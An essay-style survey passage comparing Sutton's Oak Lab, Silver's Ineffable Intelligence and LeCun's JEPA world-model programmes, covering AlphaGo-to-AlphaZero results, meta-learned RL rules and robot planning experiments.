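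Nobody has put all the parts together. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that an agent with one continuous life should have, including a world model that it keeps revising, skills learned before any reward makes them useful, and plans built from reusable smaller plans. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten. They acknowledge that the list is their own, and most of them work for a company in the field. But the list overlaps heavily with what Oak is meant to do, and they rightly argue that ten separate successes don't show that the abilities can coexist, since a method that protects old skills may, for example, interfere with revising the world model.

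### Oak Lab

In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Oak Lab is based in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. The company's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts.

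BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab describes its algorithms as learning without storing or replaying data. This is stricter than the simplest form of Dyna, where the model is little more than a record of past steps, and Wayfarer, which learns from stored past experience. An agent of this kind has to learn from each step as it happens, and any experience it simulates later must come from its learned model.

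Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the greatest ambition is a single mind that keeps all its knowledge consistent by itself, from the smallest things, such as muscle movements, to the largest, such as flying to another city. People check a language model's knowledge during training and then freeze it, but an agent that never stops learning needs some other way to keep from drifting into nonsense. Javed put more weight on abstractions, which he compared to the private vocabulary that elite athletes develop for very specific moves. He said that current systems entirely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them.

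The founders plan to start small and grow slowly, to perhaps five to fifteen people, because few researchers share the outlook they need in new colleagues. Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks this is why large laboratories, which have products to maintain, can't follow the same path. He may be right, but this makes the company hard for outsiders to judge, because they would see weak results in the first few years whether the approach was working or failing.

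In its first research post, Sutton and Javed extended to neural networks a 1992 algorithm of Sutton's that the plan lists among the starting points for Step 1. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, in tests the new version learned the real pattern in a stream of mostly meaningless signals, while the standard training method fitted the noise as well.

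## Silver's programme to reach superintelligence without human data

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, also wants agents to learn from experience, but he intends to use an enormous amount of computing power from the start. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build a "superlearner", an agent that discovers all its knowledge by trial and error and uses no human data. The programme grew out of two papers that Silver wrote with Sutton. In 2021 they and two colleagues argued that the pursuit of reward could produce every ability that makes up intelligence. In 2025 the pair predicted that agents would eventually learn far more from experience than from human data. Silver's company added the condition that an agent start without any human data, which neither paper requires. The main support for this condition comes from the board-game programs that made Silver famous.

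### One reward in a rich world

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. According to lecture slides from McGill University, this has led to great progress in separate fields, but combining the results has been very difficult. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) instead hypothesises that perception, language and every other part of intelligence serve the single objective of getting the agent more reward.

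"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to get food. To get as much as possible, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, climb to them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and keep other squirrels from finding out. A squirrel that lacks any one of these abilities will eat less, so a squirrel that eats as much as it can must have them all, even though nobody rewarded it for memory or for deceiving its rivals.

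The choice of goal matters surprisingly little. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from understanding speech, since talk of a dinner party suggests there will be dirty dishes. It might also benefit from persuading the children to make less mess. But the environment does matter, because a robot in an empty room with one dirty plate could get the maximum reward with almost no intelligence. The argument therefore applies only to environments in which a simple goal is hard to achieve fully.

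Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its authors kept asserting it without specific evidence. I think a narrower objection is stronger, because it holds even if we accept the whole squirrel argument.

The squirrel argument shows what an animal must be able to do if it gets as much food as possible, but not that an animal learning by trial and error will ever reach that point. AIXI would maximise reward almost by definition, but no computer can run it. Similarly, if a reward is locked in a safe with a ten-digit code, a perfect maximiser opens the safe, but a learner that gets nothing until the door opens has ten billion codes to try and no sign of whether it is getting closer. The reward is the same for both, so whether it is "enough" depends on the learner.

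Silver and his co-authors concede much of this. They offer no theoretical guarantee of how fast an agent will learn, and they accept that one can construct worlds in which learning fails. But they conjecture that, in practice, powerful RL agents in complex worlds will develop these abilities. They point to AlphaZero, which was rewarded only with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet mastered openings, local tactics and endgames, which earlier Go programmers had treated as separate problems. The hypothesis is therefore empirical, and the details of the Go programs matter a good deal in assessing it.

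### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first of these programs, AlphaGo, initially learned from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the moves of strong players in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. They improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained a second network to estimate who was winning. During a match, AlphaGo used a tree search that combined both networks with quick simulated games played to the end.

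A year later, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) removed human games from the training. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and the stones on the board, and it began by playing at random. A single network produced both the move probabilities and a forecast of the winner, and the program no longer used quick simulated games. In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It left out tricks that suit only Go, such as rotating the board to get extra training positions.

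| | AlphaGo (2016 match version) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human games | Random play and the rules | Random play and the rules |
| Networks | Separate ones for moves and for forecasts | One for both | One for both |
| Training time | Several months | 3 days for a smaller version, 40 days for a larger one | About 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi, 13 days for Go |
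| Main results | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Smaller version beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish; won 91% of shogi games against Elmo and 61% of Go games against AlphaGo Zero |

The training times understate how much computation the programs used, because they played many games at once. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, and AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games.

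### How search and self-play improve each other

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives every legal move a probability and forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The search then runs 1,600 simulations. At each branch it follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average forecast from the simulations that have gone through move *a*, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of simulations from this position so far, n(a) is the number that went through *a*, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability or that few simulations have tried.

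Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1. A's simulations have an average value of 0.1. After 12 simulations, all through A, A's score has fallen to 0.340 while B's has risen to 0.346, so the search tries B for the first time. If B leads to positions worth 0.4, the search keeps returning to it, and B ends up with about 93% of the 1,600 simulations.

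The program normally plays the move with the most simulations, with some randomness early in the game, and stores each move's share of the simulations. After the game, it trains the network to give B a probability closer to 0.93 than to 0.1, and to predict the actual winner from each position. The next search starts with these better probabilities and predictions, so it spends less effort on A and can look further ahead along B. This improves the search results, which are then used to train the network again. Training keeps what the search found in the network, whereas plain lookahead search discards its work after each move.

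Self-play also avoids the problem of sparse rewards, where an untrained agent succeeds too rarely to learn. Two random players are evenly matched, so one of them wins and the network gets useful information from the start. The opponent then improves along with the agent, which keeps the difficulty at the right level. Very few tasks outside competitive games adjust their difficulty in this way.

Search remained essential to AlphaGo Zero after training. The larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten games for every one lost, so the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

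### How much the human games mattered

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain why their firm, Sequoia, invested in Silver's company. They credit the rise from AlphaGo's rating of about 3,700 to AlphaGo Zero's rating of over 5,000 to learning purely from self-play. But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In tests reported with AlphaGo Zero, a newer network design added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating, and merging its two networks into one added about 600 more. Those gains don't transfer exactly to the full system, but they suggest that much of the rise came from the network changes rather than from dropping human data.

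A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. Master's rating of 4,858 was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, and it lost their match 89–11. The researchers also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

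Human data was therefore unnecessary in Go, and leaving it out probably helped somewhat. The result is remarkable, but it does not show that human data prevents discovery. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), a post by another investor, celebrates a move against Lee Sedol that centuries of Go teaching would have rejected, but the version of AlphaGo that played it had first learned from human games.

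### The era of experience

By 2025 most of the field had moved to language models. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton explain why they expected it to move back. They argue that the human data that can improve a strong agent is running out, and that it doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. A fixed procedure for generating artificial data won't help for long, because an improving agent will outgrow it. The data has to improve with the agent, as it does in self-play.

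Silver and Sutton expect agents in this new era to differ from chatbots in four ways. First, an agent will have one long stream of experience rather than a series of short conversations. A health assistant might track a user's sleep and exercise for months, and make a recommendation that has no effect this week but is meant to produce a result next year. This is close to the Alberta Plan's requirement that agents learn continually, though Silver and Sutton expect this rather than require it.

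Besides exchanging text with people, such agents will run programs, operate computers through the screen as a person would, and control instruments such as telescopes or laboratory robot arms. Silver and Sutton saw the early computer-using agents of 2024 and 2025 as the start of this move beyond text.

The third difference is in the reward. When an expert reads a cake recipe and rates it, the reward reflects the expert's opinion, and an agent can never discover a recipe better than the expert can recognise. When someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward is "grounded", because it measures what the agent's action did. People can thus supply grounded rewards, as can exam results, heart rates or the measured strength of a new material. (Silver and Sutton also sketch a way for users to adjust which of these signals count.)

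Finally, agents will plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for computation, and they worry that agents trained on human thought would inherit its errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by experimenting. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that agents learn a world model and use it to plan. For example, the health assistant could predict how going to a gym would change the user's heart rate and sleep before recommending it.

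None of the four features rules out pretraining. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system and one of the paper's leading examples, first learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton write that a small amount of human data may enable a large amount of autonomous learning. A language model with tools, a long memory and grounded rewards would fit much of their description. Anyone who accepts the 2025 paper can therefore still reject the plan to start without human data.

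### The gap between games and the world

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach lost ground to language models, and they explain why. RL agents mastered Go, poker and StarCraft II, but never made the move from simulation to reality. Simulations are closed problems with one precise reward, while real problems are open-ended and their rewards are many and seem ill-defined. Language models were less able to discover things for themselves, but they could do almost every kind of task to some extent.

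Go avoids several difficulties found in other domains. The rules give the program a perfect model for its search, every game ends with a clear winner, and a lost game wastes only electricity. The speed of play may matter most. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 19 games a second over its three-day run. If each game had been an hour-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 560 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the problem of speed in another context, where they argue that slow drug trials naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

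Self-play can also leave gaps in what an agent learns, even in the game it trains on. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a strong AlphaZero-style program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games with strategies that KataGo had evidently not learned to handle in millions of games against itself.

The 2025 paper's optimism is based on agents that can now operate computers and RL methods that now work on open-ended reasoning. Both are good reasons to think that RL can work outside simulators. But the computer-using agents it cites are language models, and so is DeepSeek's reasoning model, its other main example besides AlphaProof. These models had already learned a great deal about the world from human text. The best evidence that RL can move beyond simulators therefore comes from systems that started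 with the kind of human data Silver's company refuses to use.

### What Ineffable Intelligence plans to build

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from the company, its partners and its investors. In an announcement by Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable describes a superlearner that will discover everything from its own experience, "from elementary motor skills through to profound intellectual breakthroughs". The superlearner is supposed to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin describe an agent that learns without pretraining or imitation, from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

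A simulated world avoids the 560-year problem because the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. NVIDIA, which is helping to design the computing system, says an agent learning this way has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops, producing its own training data. The agent's experience will also be very different from human language, so it may need new network designs and training algorithms.

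None of this explains what the worlds contain or what earns a reward in them, which by the logic of the 2021 paper are the questions that matter most. An agent alone in a simulated landscape would have little reason to invent language. Several agents that gain by cooperating might, and it may be significant that Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on teams of game-playing agents at DeepMind, now heads the company's science team. Even then the language would be their own. To learn English they would need contact with people or their writing, and it isn't obvious where experience would end and human data begin. (Silver and Sutton note that the two are not exact opposites, since a dog learns only from experience but people are part of that experience.)

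The third known element is automated discovery of learning algorithms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Junhyuk Oh will run reinforcement learning at the company, and takes the appointment as a sign that Ineffable will automate part of its own research. Oh led the work that makes such automation plausible.

### A learning rule that people did not write

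In temporal-difference learning, an agent moves its estimate of a situation's value towards a target chosen by people, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), including Silver, used a machine to determine the target instead.

Their agents output a policy and several predictions, some of which have no predefined meaning. A second network, called the meta-network, takes a stretch of an agent's experience as input and produces targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent adjusts itself towards those targets, so the meta-network is the learning rule. While many agents learn in many games, an outer process adjusts the meta-network to increase the reward they earn. Afterwards the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

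One rule, Disco57, was developed on 57 Atari games. Its average score on them, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 13.86 on a scale where 1 is human performance. This beat every existing rule, including that of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, and took less computing than MuZero. Its results on other games are a better test, because it wasn't developed on them. Disco57 also beat all published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with constantly changing levels. In NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, it would have placed third among more than 40 teams in a 2021 competition, without the knowledge of the game that the leading entries used.

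A second rule, Disco103, was developed on 103 environments, including ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and reached human level in Crafter, a survival game in which Disco57 had been weaker. More varied experience produced a more general rule, which is encouraging for a company that plans to build many worlds. However, people still designed the overall setup, including the kinds of prediction available, and every test was a game or a simulation.

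### Where Silver and Sutton part

Sutton is delighted with AlphaZero, but he thinks Go is a special case because the program already knows how every move changes the board. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he argued that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent and any simulation of it is "microscopic". A simulator can't reproduce the wear in a robot's motors, let alone what is going on in another person's mind. He was speaking about simulation and artificial data in general, but the objection applies directly to Silver's company.

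His co-founder Khurram Javed discussed self-driving cars, many of which learn largely in simulation. He said this works because engineers keep comparing the simulator with real driving and correcting it, so the method still depends on people. Javed and Sutton do not object to an agent practising in its own world model, because the agent can correct that model whenever a prediction fails.

By this standard, a world built by Ineffable's engineers is a form of human knowledge, because they decide which materials exist, how they behave and what is worth discovering. An agent in such a simulator could hardly learn any true laws of physics except those the engineers had programmed.

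Oh's results suggest an answer that doesn't require an accurate simulator. A way of learning carried over from Atari to NetHack, and the new agents acquired their knowledge of NetHack by playing it. If Silver's simulated worlds can teach an agent to learn quickly, mistakes in their physics may matter much less, because the agent can learn the real physics later. So far that transfer has only been from one game to another. The test would be to give an agent trained in simulated worlds control of a real robot and measure how much sooner it masters a new task than an agent that starts from nothing.

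## LeCun's programme of world models learned by observation

Silver plans to have agents act in simulated worlds from the start, whereas Yann LeCun would rather have machines learn how the real world behaves mostly by watching it. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), proposes a machine that uses this knowledge to plan its actions and relies on trial and error as little as possible. He says that almost all the paper's ideas have appeared elsewhere. His contribution is a way of combining them, which his company, AMI Labs, now pursues.

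LeCun dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence highly specialised. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026), he defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with little or no prior training.

### Why watching should come first

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun wrote in 2022 that machines had gone through millions of trials in simulators and still fell far short of human reliability. He thinks the teenager's advantage comes from prior knowledge. Someone who understands how heavy objects move knows to slow down for a bend without first skidding off one, while a car that learns purely by trial and error may need thousands of attempts. In the real world those attempts are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

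LeCun's other complaint is that a reward carries very little information. A game that ends in a win or a loss gives the learner at most one bit, so AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games produced at most 0.6 megabytes of results. The program learned so much from them because its search used the exact rules of Go to give it a detailed target for every position. An agent without exact rules needs another source of detail, and LeCun proposes using the next observation. Each new video frame can correct a prediction in hundreds of ways, whether or not the agent receives a reward.

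Under the heading "Reward is not enough", LeCun replies to the 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues. He argues that if an agent learns its world model by predicting what it will observe, prediction trains most of its parameters and reward plays a relatively minor role. The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and his co-authors claim that reward is sufficient as a goal, while LeCun claims that it is a poor training signal. Both claims could hold for a squirrel that cares only about food but learns most of what it knows about branches by looking at them.

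In his 2026 lecture, LeCun adds an argument about the quantity of data. A large language model trains on about 90 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 110 trillion bytes through the optic nerves. The comparison shows that sensory data is plentiful, but not that each byte is as useful as a byte of text, since one moment of vision is much like the next. LeCun's colleagues have trained a model on over a million hours of video, more than sixty times the child's waking hours, but it can't clear a dinner table, so the number of hours evidently isn't the most important factor.

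LeCun leaves open how much a machine can learn by watching. He lists five ways an agent can learn about the world: watching a recording, directing its gaze, watching someone else act, moving through a scene, and acting on it. Passive recordings may cover too little of a complex environment, so the agent may need built-in curiosity to seek out situations that its model predicts badly.

### The parts of the agent

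The 2022 design has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states. The world model predicts the results of a proposed series of actions. A cost module scores the agent's "discomfort" in each state, and the agent tries to keep this score low. The designers fix one part of the cost, which can include safety limits. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort, so it is essentially a value function with the sign reversed. The actor proposes actions, and a "configurator" prepares the other modules for the current task.

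The agent can act in two ways. In Mode 1, a policy maps the current state directly to an action. In Mode 2, the actor uses the world model to search for a good sequence of actions. Mode 2 is slow and can handle only one task at a time, so LeCun suggests training the policy to imitate Mode 2's results. AlphaGo Zero similarly trained its network on the outcome of each search.

### How a JEPA learns

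The world model is the hardest part to build. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict details that don't matter for planning, such as every ripple on a pond. When several futures are possible, simple models of this kind also tend to produce a blurred average of them. LeCun therefore proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact description of the future instead of the future image.

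*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, presents an unusually simple JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the current video frame into a list of 192 numbers, z_t, and the next frame into another such list, z_(t+1). A second network, the predictor, takes z_t and the action a_t taken between the two frames and produces a prediction of the second list, ẑ_(t+1). Training adjusts both networks to bring this prediction closer to z_(t+1).

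On its own, this objective has a useless perfect solution. If the encoder outputs 192 zeros for every frame, the predictor only has to guess zeros and is never wrong. Researchers call this collapse. A robot with a collapsed model would have the same description for being at its dock and being stuck under a sofa, and could not plan to get from one to the other. LeWorldModel's loss therefore has a second term:

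loss = ‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual encodings. The second projects Z, a batch of encodings, onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a standard bell curve. If all the frames had the same encoding, the values would form a single spike and the penalty would be large. The weight λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs tuning, compared with six in the previous method that trained the whole model from pixels.

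In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel with and without the second term on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. A linear formula applied to the encoding accounted for 95% of the variation in the block's state when the term was included, and none of it when the term was left out.

In LeCun's original design, the predictor also receives a "latent variable", which stands for whatever the present does not determine about the future. When a car approaches a fork, for example, one value could stand for the left branch and another for the right, so the model can represent both futures. LeWorldModel leaves out the latent variable and makes a single prediction.

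### Planning by optimising actions

To set LeWorldModel a task, a user supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into a goal encoding, z_g. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

cost(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the encoding that the model predicts after the last of H actions. The task needs no reward, and the model never has to practise it.

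Suppose a robot is 5 metres from its dock, can move up to 2 metres at a time, and encodes only its position. It plans three moves ahead. For moves of 1, 1 and 1, the model predicts position 3, at a cost of (3 − 5)² = 4. For moves of 2, 2 and 1, it predicts position 5, at a cost of 0, so the planner chooses this series. The robot makes the first move, but its wheels slip and it travels only 1.5 metres. The rest of the plan would leave it half a metre short, so it plans again from position 1.5 and finds, for example, moves of 2, 1.5 and 0. Engineers have used this cycle of planning, acting briefly and planning again, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun adds the idea of learning both the model and the cost.

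Real plans have too many possibilities to list, so LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method, which draws many random series of actions, runs each through the predictor, keeps the best and draws the next batch from around them. Because the predictor is a neural network, a planner can also calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost, and improve the plan step by step. Ordinary trial-and-error learning can't do this because the calculation can't be made through the real world.

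LeCun often uses the example of a trip from an office in New York to Paris, which can't be planned as a series of small steps. He wants a stack of JEPAs in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. The plan at the top level might be to get to the airport. That becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan might be to take a taxi, and so on down to muscle movements. The hierarchy serves the same purpose as Sutton's options. LeCun admits that he doesn't know how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, and calls it the most mysterious part of his design.

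### Robot arms that learned from video

The best-known test on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta that included LeCun. The team first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict the encodings of the missing parts. To avoid collapse, they took the target encodings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

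The videos came with no data on actions, so this model could not yet predict the effect of a robot's commands. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The recordings had no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, then controlled arms of the same type in two laboratories that were not in the data.

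The tests compared it mainly with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Octo had trained on over a million recordings before the researchers adapted it to the same type of arm. The success rates below are averages over both laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
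| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each action took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel wastes effort when the aim is to plan.

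The results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but rough. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. People also did most of the long-range planning. For pick-and-place, they supplied pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

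### From LeWorldModel to LeWAM

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and can be trained on one GPU in a few hours, using recorded observations and actions. It does not need a large video collection. On four simulated tasks, Maes and colleagues compared it with DINO-WM, which plans using a large image encoder pretrained by other researchers. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. It did better at pushing a T-shaped block and moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions.

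It also lost on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect the anti-collapse term is the cause. This term makes the method stable, but it spreads the encodings over 192 dimensions even when the agent's position needs only two, which may distort how the model represents a very simple environment.

Distant goals are a bigger problem. The usual tests take the goal image from 25 steps later in a recording. When Fu and colleagues took it from 100 steps later on four manipulation tasks, LeWorldModel succeeded only 10.9% of the time. Hardly any random sequence of 100 actions does anything useful, and prediction errors also build up.

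Their own model, LeWAM, succeeded 46.2% of the time. (*A Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) uses the same name for a different system.) LeWAM learns the encoder, the predictor and a policy together. The policy learns from the recorded actions and proposes similar sequences. The predictor predicts where each sequence would lead, and the planner adjusts the actions to bring the predicted end state closer to the goal. On ten tasks with nearer goals, LeWAM averaged 93.5%, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On one task, handing over an object, the rates were 83.3% and 2.8%.

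Much of this gain comes from imitation. Across four tasks, the policy alone succeeded 86.7% of the time, and planning raised that rate. The recordings include expert demonstrations, so LeWAM resembles the first AlphaGo, which combined search with moves learned from human games. The tests on real robots used the policy without planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts, compared with 35 for a standard imitation method and 26 for a much larger robot model. LeWAM is therefore good evidence that a world model and a policy work well together, but weaker evidence that planning can replace learned behaviour.

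### When the model matches the world

A planner that minimises the distance between encodings works only if that distance reflects how far apart the actual states are. If a robot's encoding put the dock and the sofa close together, the robot might stop at the sofa when sent to the dock. In May 2026, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gave the first proof of when a JEPA recovers the true state. The proof assumes that a set of independent, bell-curve-shaped variables lies behind the observations. If the model meets its training objectives, its encoding matches those variables up to a linear transformation, which is enough for optimal planning. If it meets the objectives only approximately, the match worsens gradually.

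An imperfect match can be good enough. If a map is rotated, its axes no longer point north and east, but the nearest town is still the nearest. The drawback, as *DSReg* (2026) points out, is that each learned number may mix several physical quantities, so a user can't simply read off the position of one object.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. According to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), it covers pairs of passively observed frames but not the effects of actions, which a planner needs. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) adds that the proof requires the encoding to have exactly as many dimensions as the world has variables, and broad coverage of possible states. One might expect trouble like LeWorldModel's in the two rooms when these conditions fail.

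Experiments from the same month show that current models are fragile. When *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a testing platform that LeCun helped develop, varied features such as colour, size and background, planning success fell sharply for most models, even under mild changes. The size of a model's prediction errors was also a poor guide to whether its plans would work. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) later traced many failures to situations that are rare in the training data. Training compares one prediction at a time with a real next frame, but planning feeds the model's predictions back into it, often for unrecorded actions.

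Sometimes the encoding lacks information the task requires. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026), the rotation of a robot's gripper was almost impossible to recover from LeWorldModel's encoding, with a correlation of at most 0.11. Training the model on the robot's state as well raised the correlation to 0.98. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found that an encoder can drop small objects and still predict well, because most of the picture stays the same. Training the encodings to also reveal which action the agent took fixed this. Wayfarer, the Atari agent from Alberta, handles countdown timers the same way. In both cases, training on the agent's actions helps the encoder pick out the parts of the scene that matter to the agent.

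Larger video models are more robust. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared several frozen encoders on simulated manipulation tasks, adding the same small predictor to each. With corrupted or partly covered images, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 attempts, while two encoders trained in other ways completed 12 and 1. Broad video training seems to make encoders much more robust to these changes, although the best one still failed more than half the time.

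### Short tasks and small worlds

The obvious objection to LeCun's programme is its modest results. The systems push blocks and move cups, usually toward a goal given as an image, and most run only in simulation. None can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a frontier language model. The systems built so far also leave out much of the 2022 design. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC have no hierarchy, critic or configurator, and they use the distance to a goal image in place of the agent's built-in drives.

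LeCun replies that the comparison favours language models because language is the easy part. He says in his lecture that they can write code and win medals at the mathematics olympiad, but no robot can clear the table untaught, as a ten-year-old can. This is a fair point about robots, but it doesn't show that JEPAs will solve the problem. LeCun promises physical common sense, so his programme should eventually outperform other approaches on physical tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo is a first step towards that.

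Other researchers are trying to extend the short planning horizon. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) predicts the result of a series of actions at once, which makes errors grow more slowly and raises average success. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a higher-level planner to give LeWAM a series of nearer goals. These are sensible steps, but nobody has yet shown that a stack of JEPAs can learn its own subgoals from video, a problem LeCun listed first among his open questions in 2022.

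AMI Labs also targets areas where language models have less of an advantage. A modern jet engine has over a thousand sensors, and LeCun wants models that learn from sensor recordings to predict what an intervention would do. He hopes to extend this to factories, cells and human organs. In the longer term, the company aims to build agents with persistent memory that plan at several levels and handle new tasks without training. However, the planning results in his lecture come from single-level models developed at Meta and at universities.

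### What LeCun and Sutton share

LeCun and Sutton agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want an agent that learns a model of its world, predicts abstract states instead of raw images, and plans at several time scales. Both combine a fast policy with slower planning, and LeCun cites Sutton's Dyna as an early example of planning with a learned model. Both also doubt that language models lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun told an audience in Paris that merely scaling them up was "just not going to" get there, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

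Sutton and LeCun differ over reward. For Sutton, the environment supplies a reward whose workings the agent doesn't know, and the agent's only goal is to get more of it. LeCun wants designers to build the cost into the agent as a known function, so that the planner can calculate how to lower it. In his lecture he advises researchers to abandon RL for model-predictive control, and to use RL only when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic. That exception may be large, because the experiments on brittleness suggest that plans often go wrong outside the training data, and a critic that learns to predict future costs is already a standard part of RL.

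LeCun and Sutton also disagree about where knowledge should come from. The Alberta Plan rules out special training sets, whereas V-JEPA 2 is first trained on one of the largest video collections in the field. Sutton would object that the model stops learning before the robot starts work, because its designers freeze it. Some JEPA researchers have begun to change this. *AdaJEPA* (2026) keeps adjusting the model while the agent acts, and it recovered from changes in a maze's dynamics that the frozen version could not handle. *Stuck in Place* (2026) stores recent steps and uses them to correct predictions near places the agent has just visited, but it starts every episode with an empty memory, while Sutton's agent would never reset.

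## Language models extended with reinforcement learning

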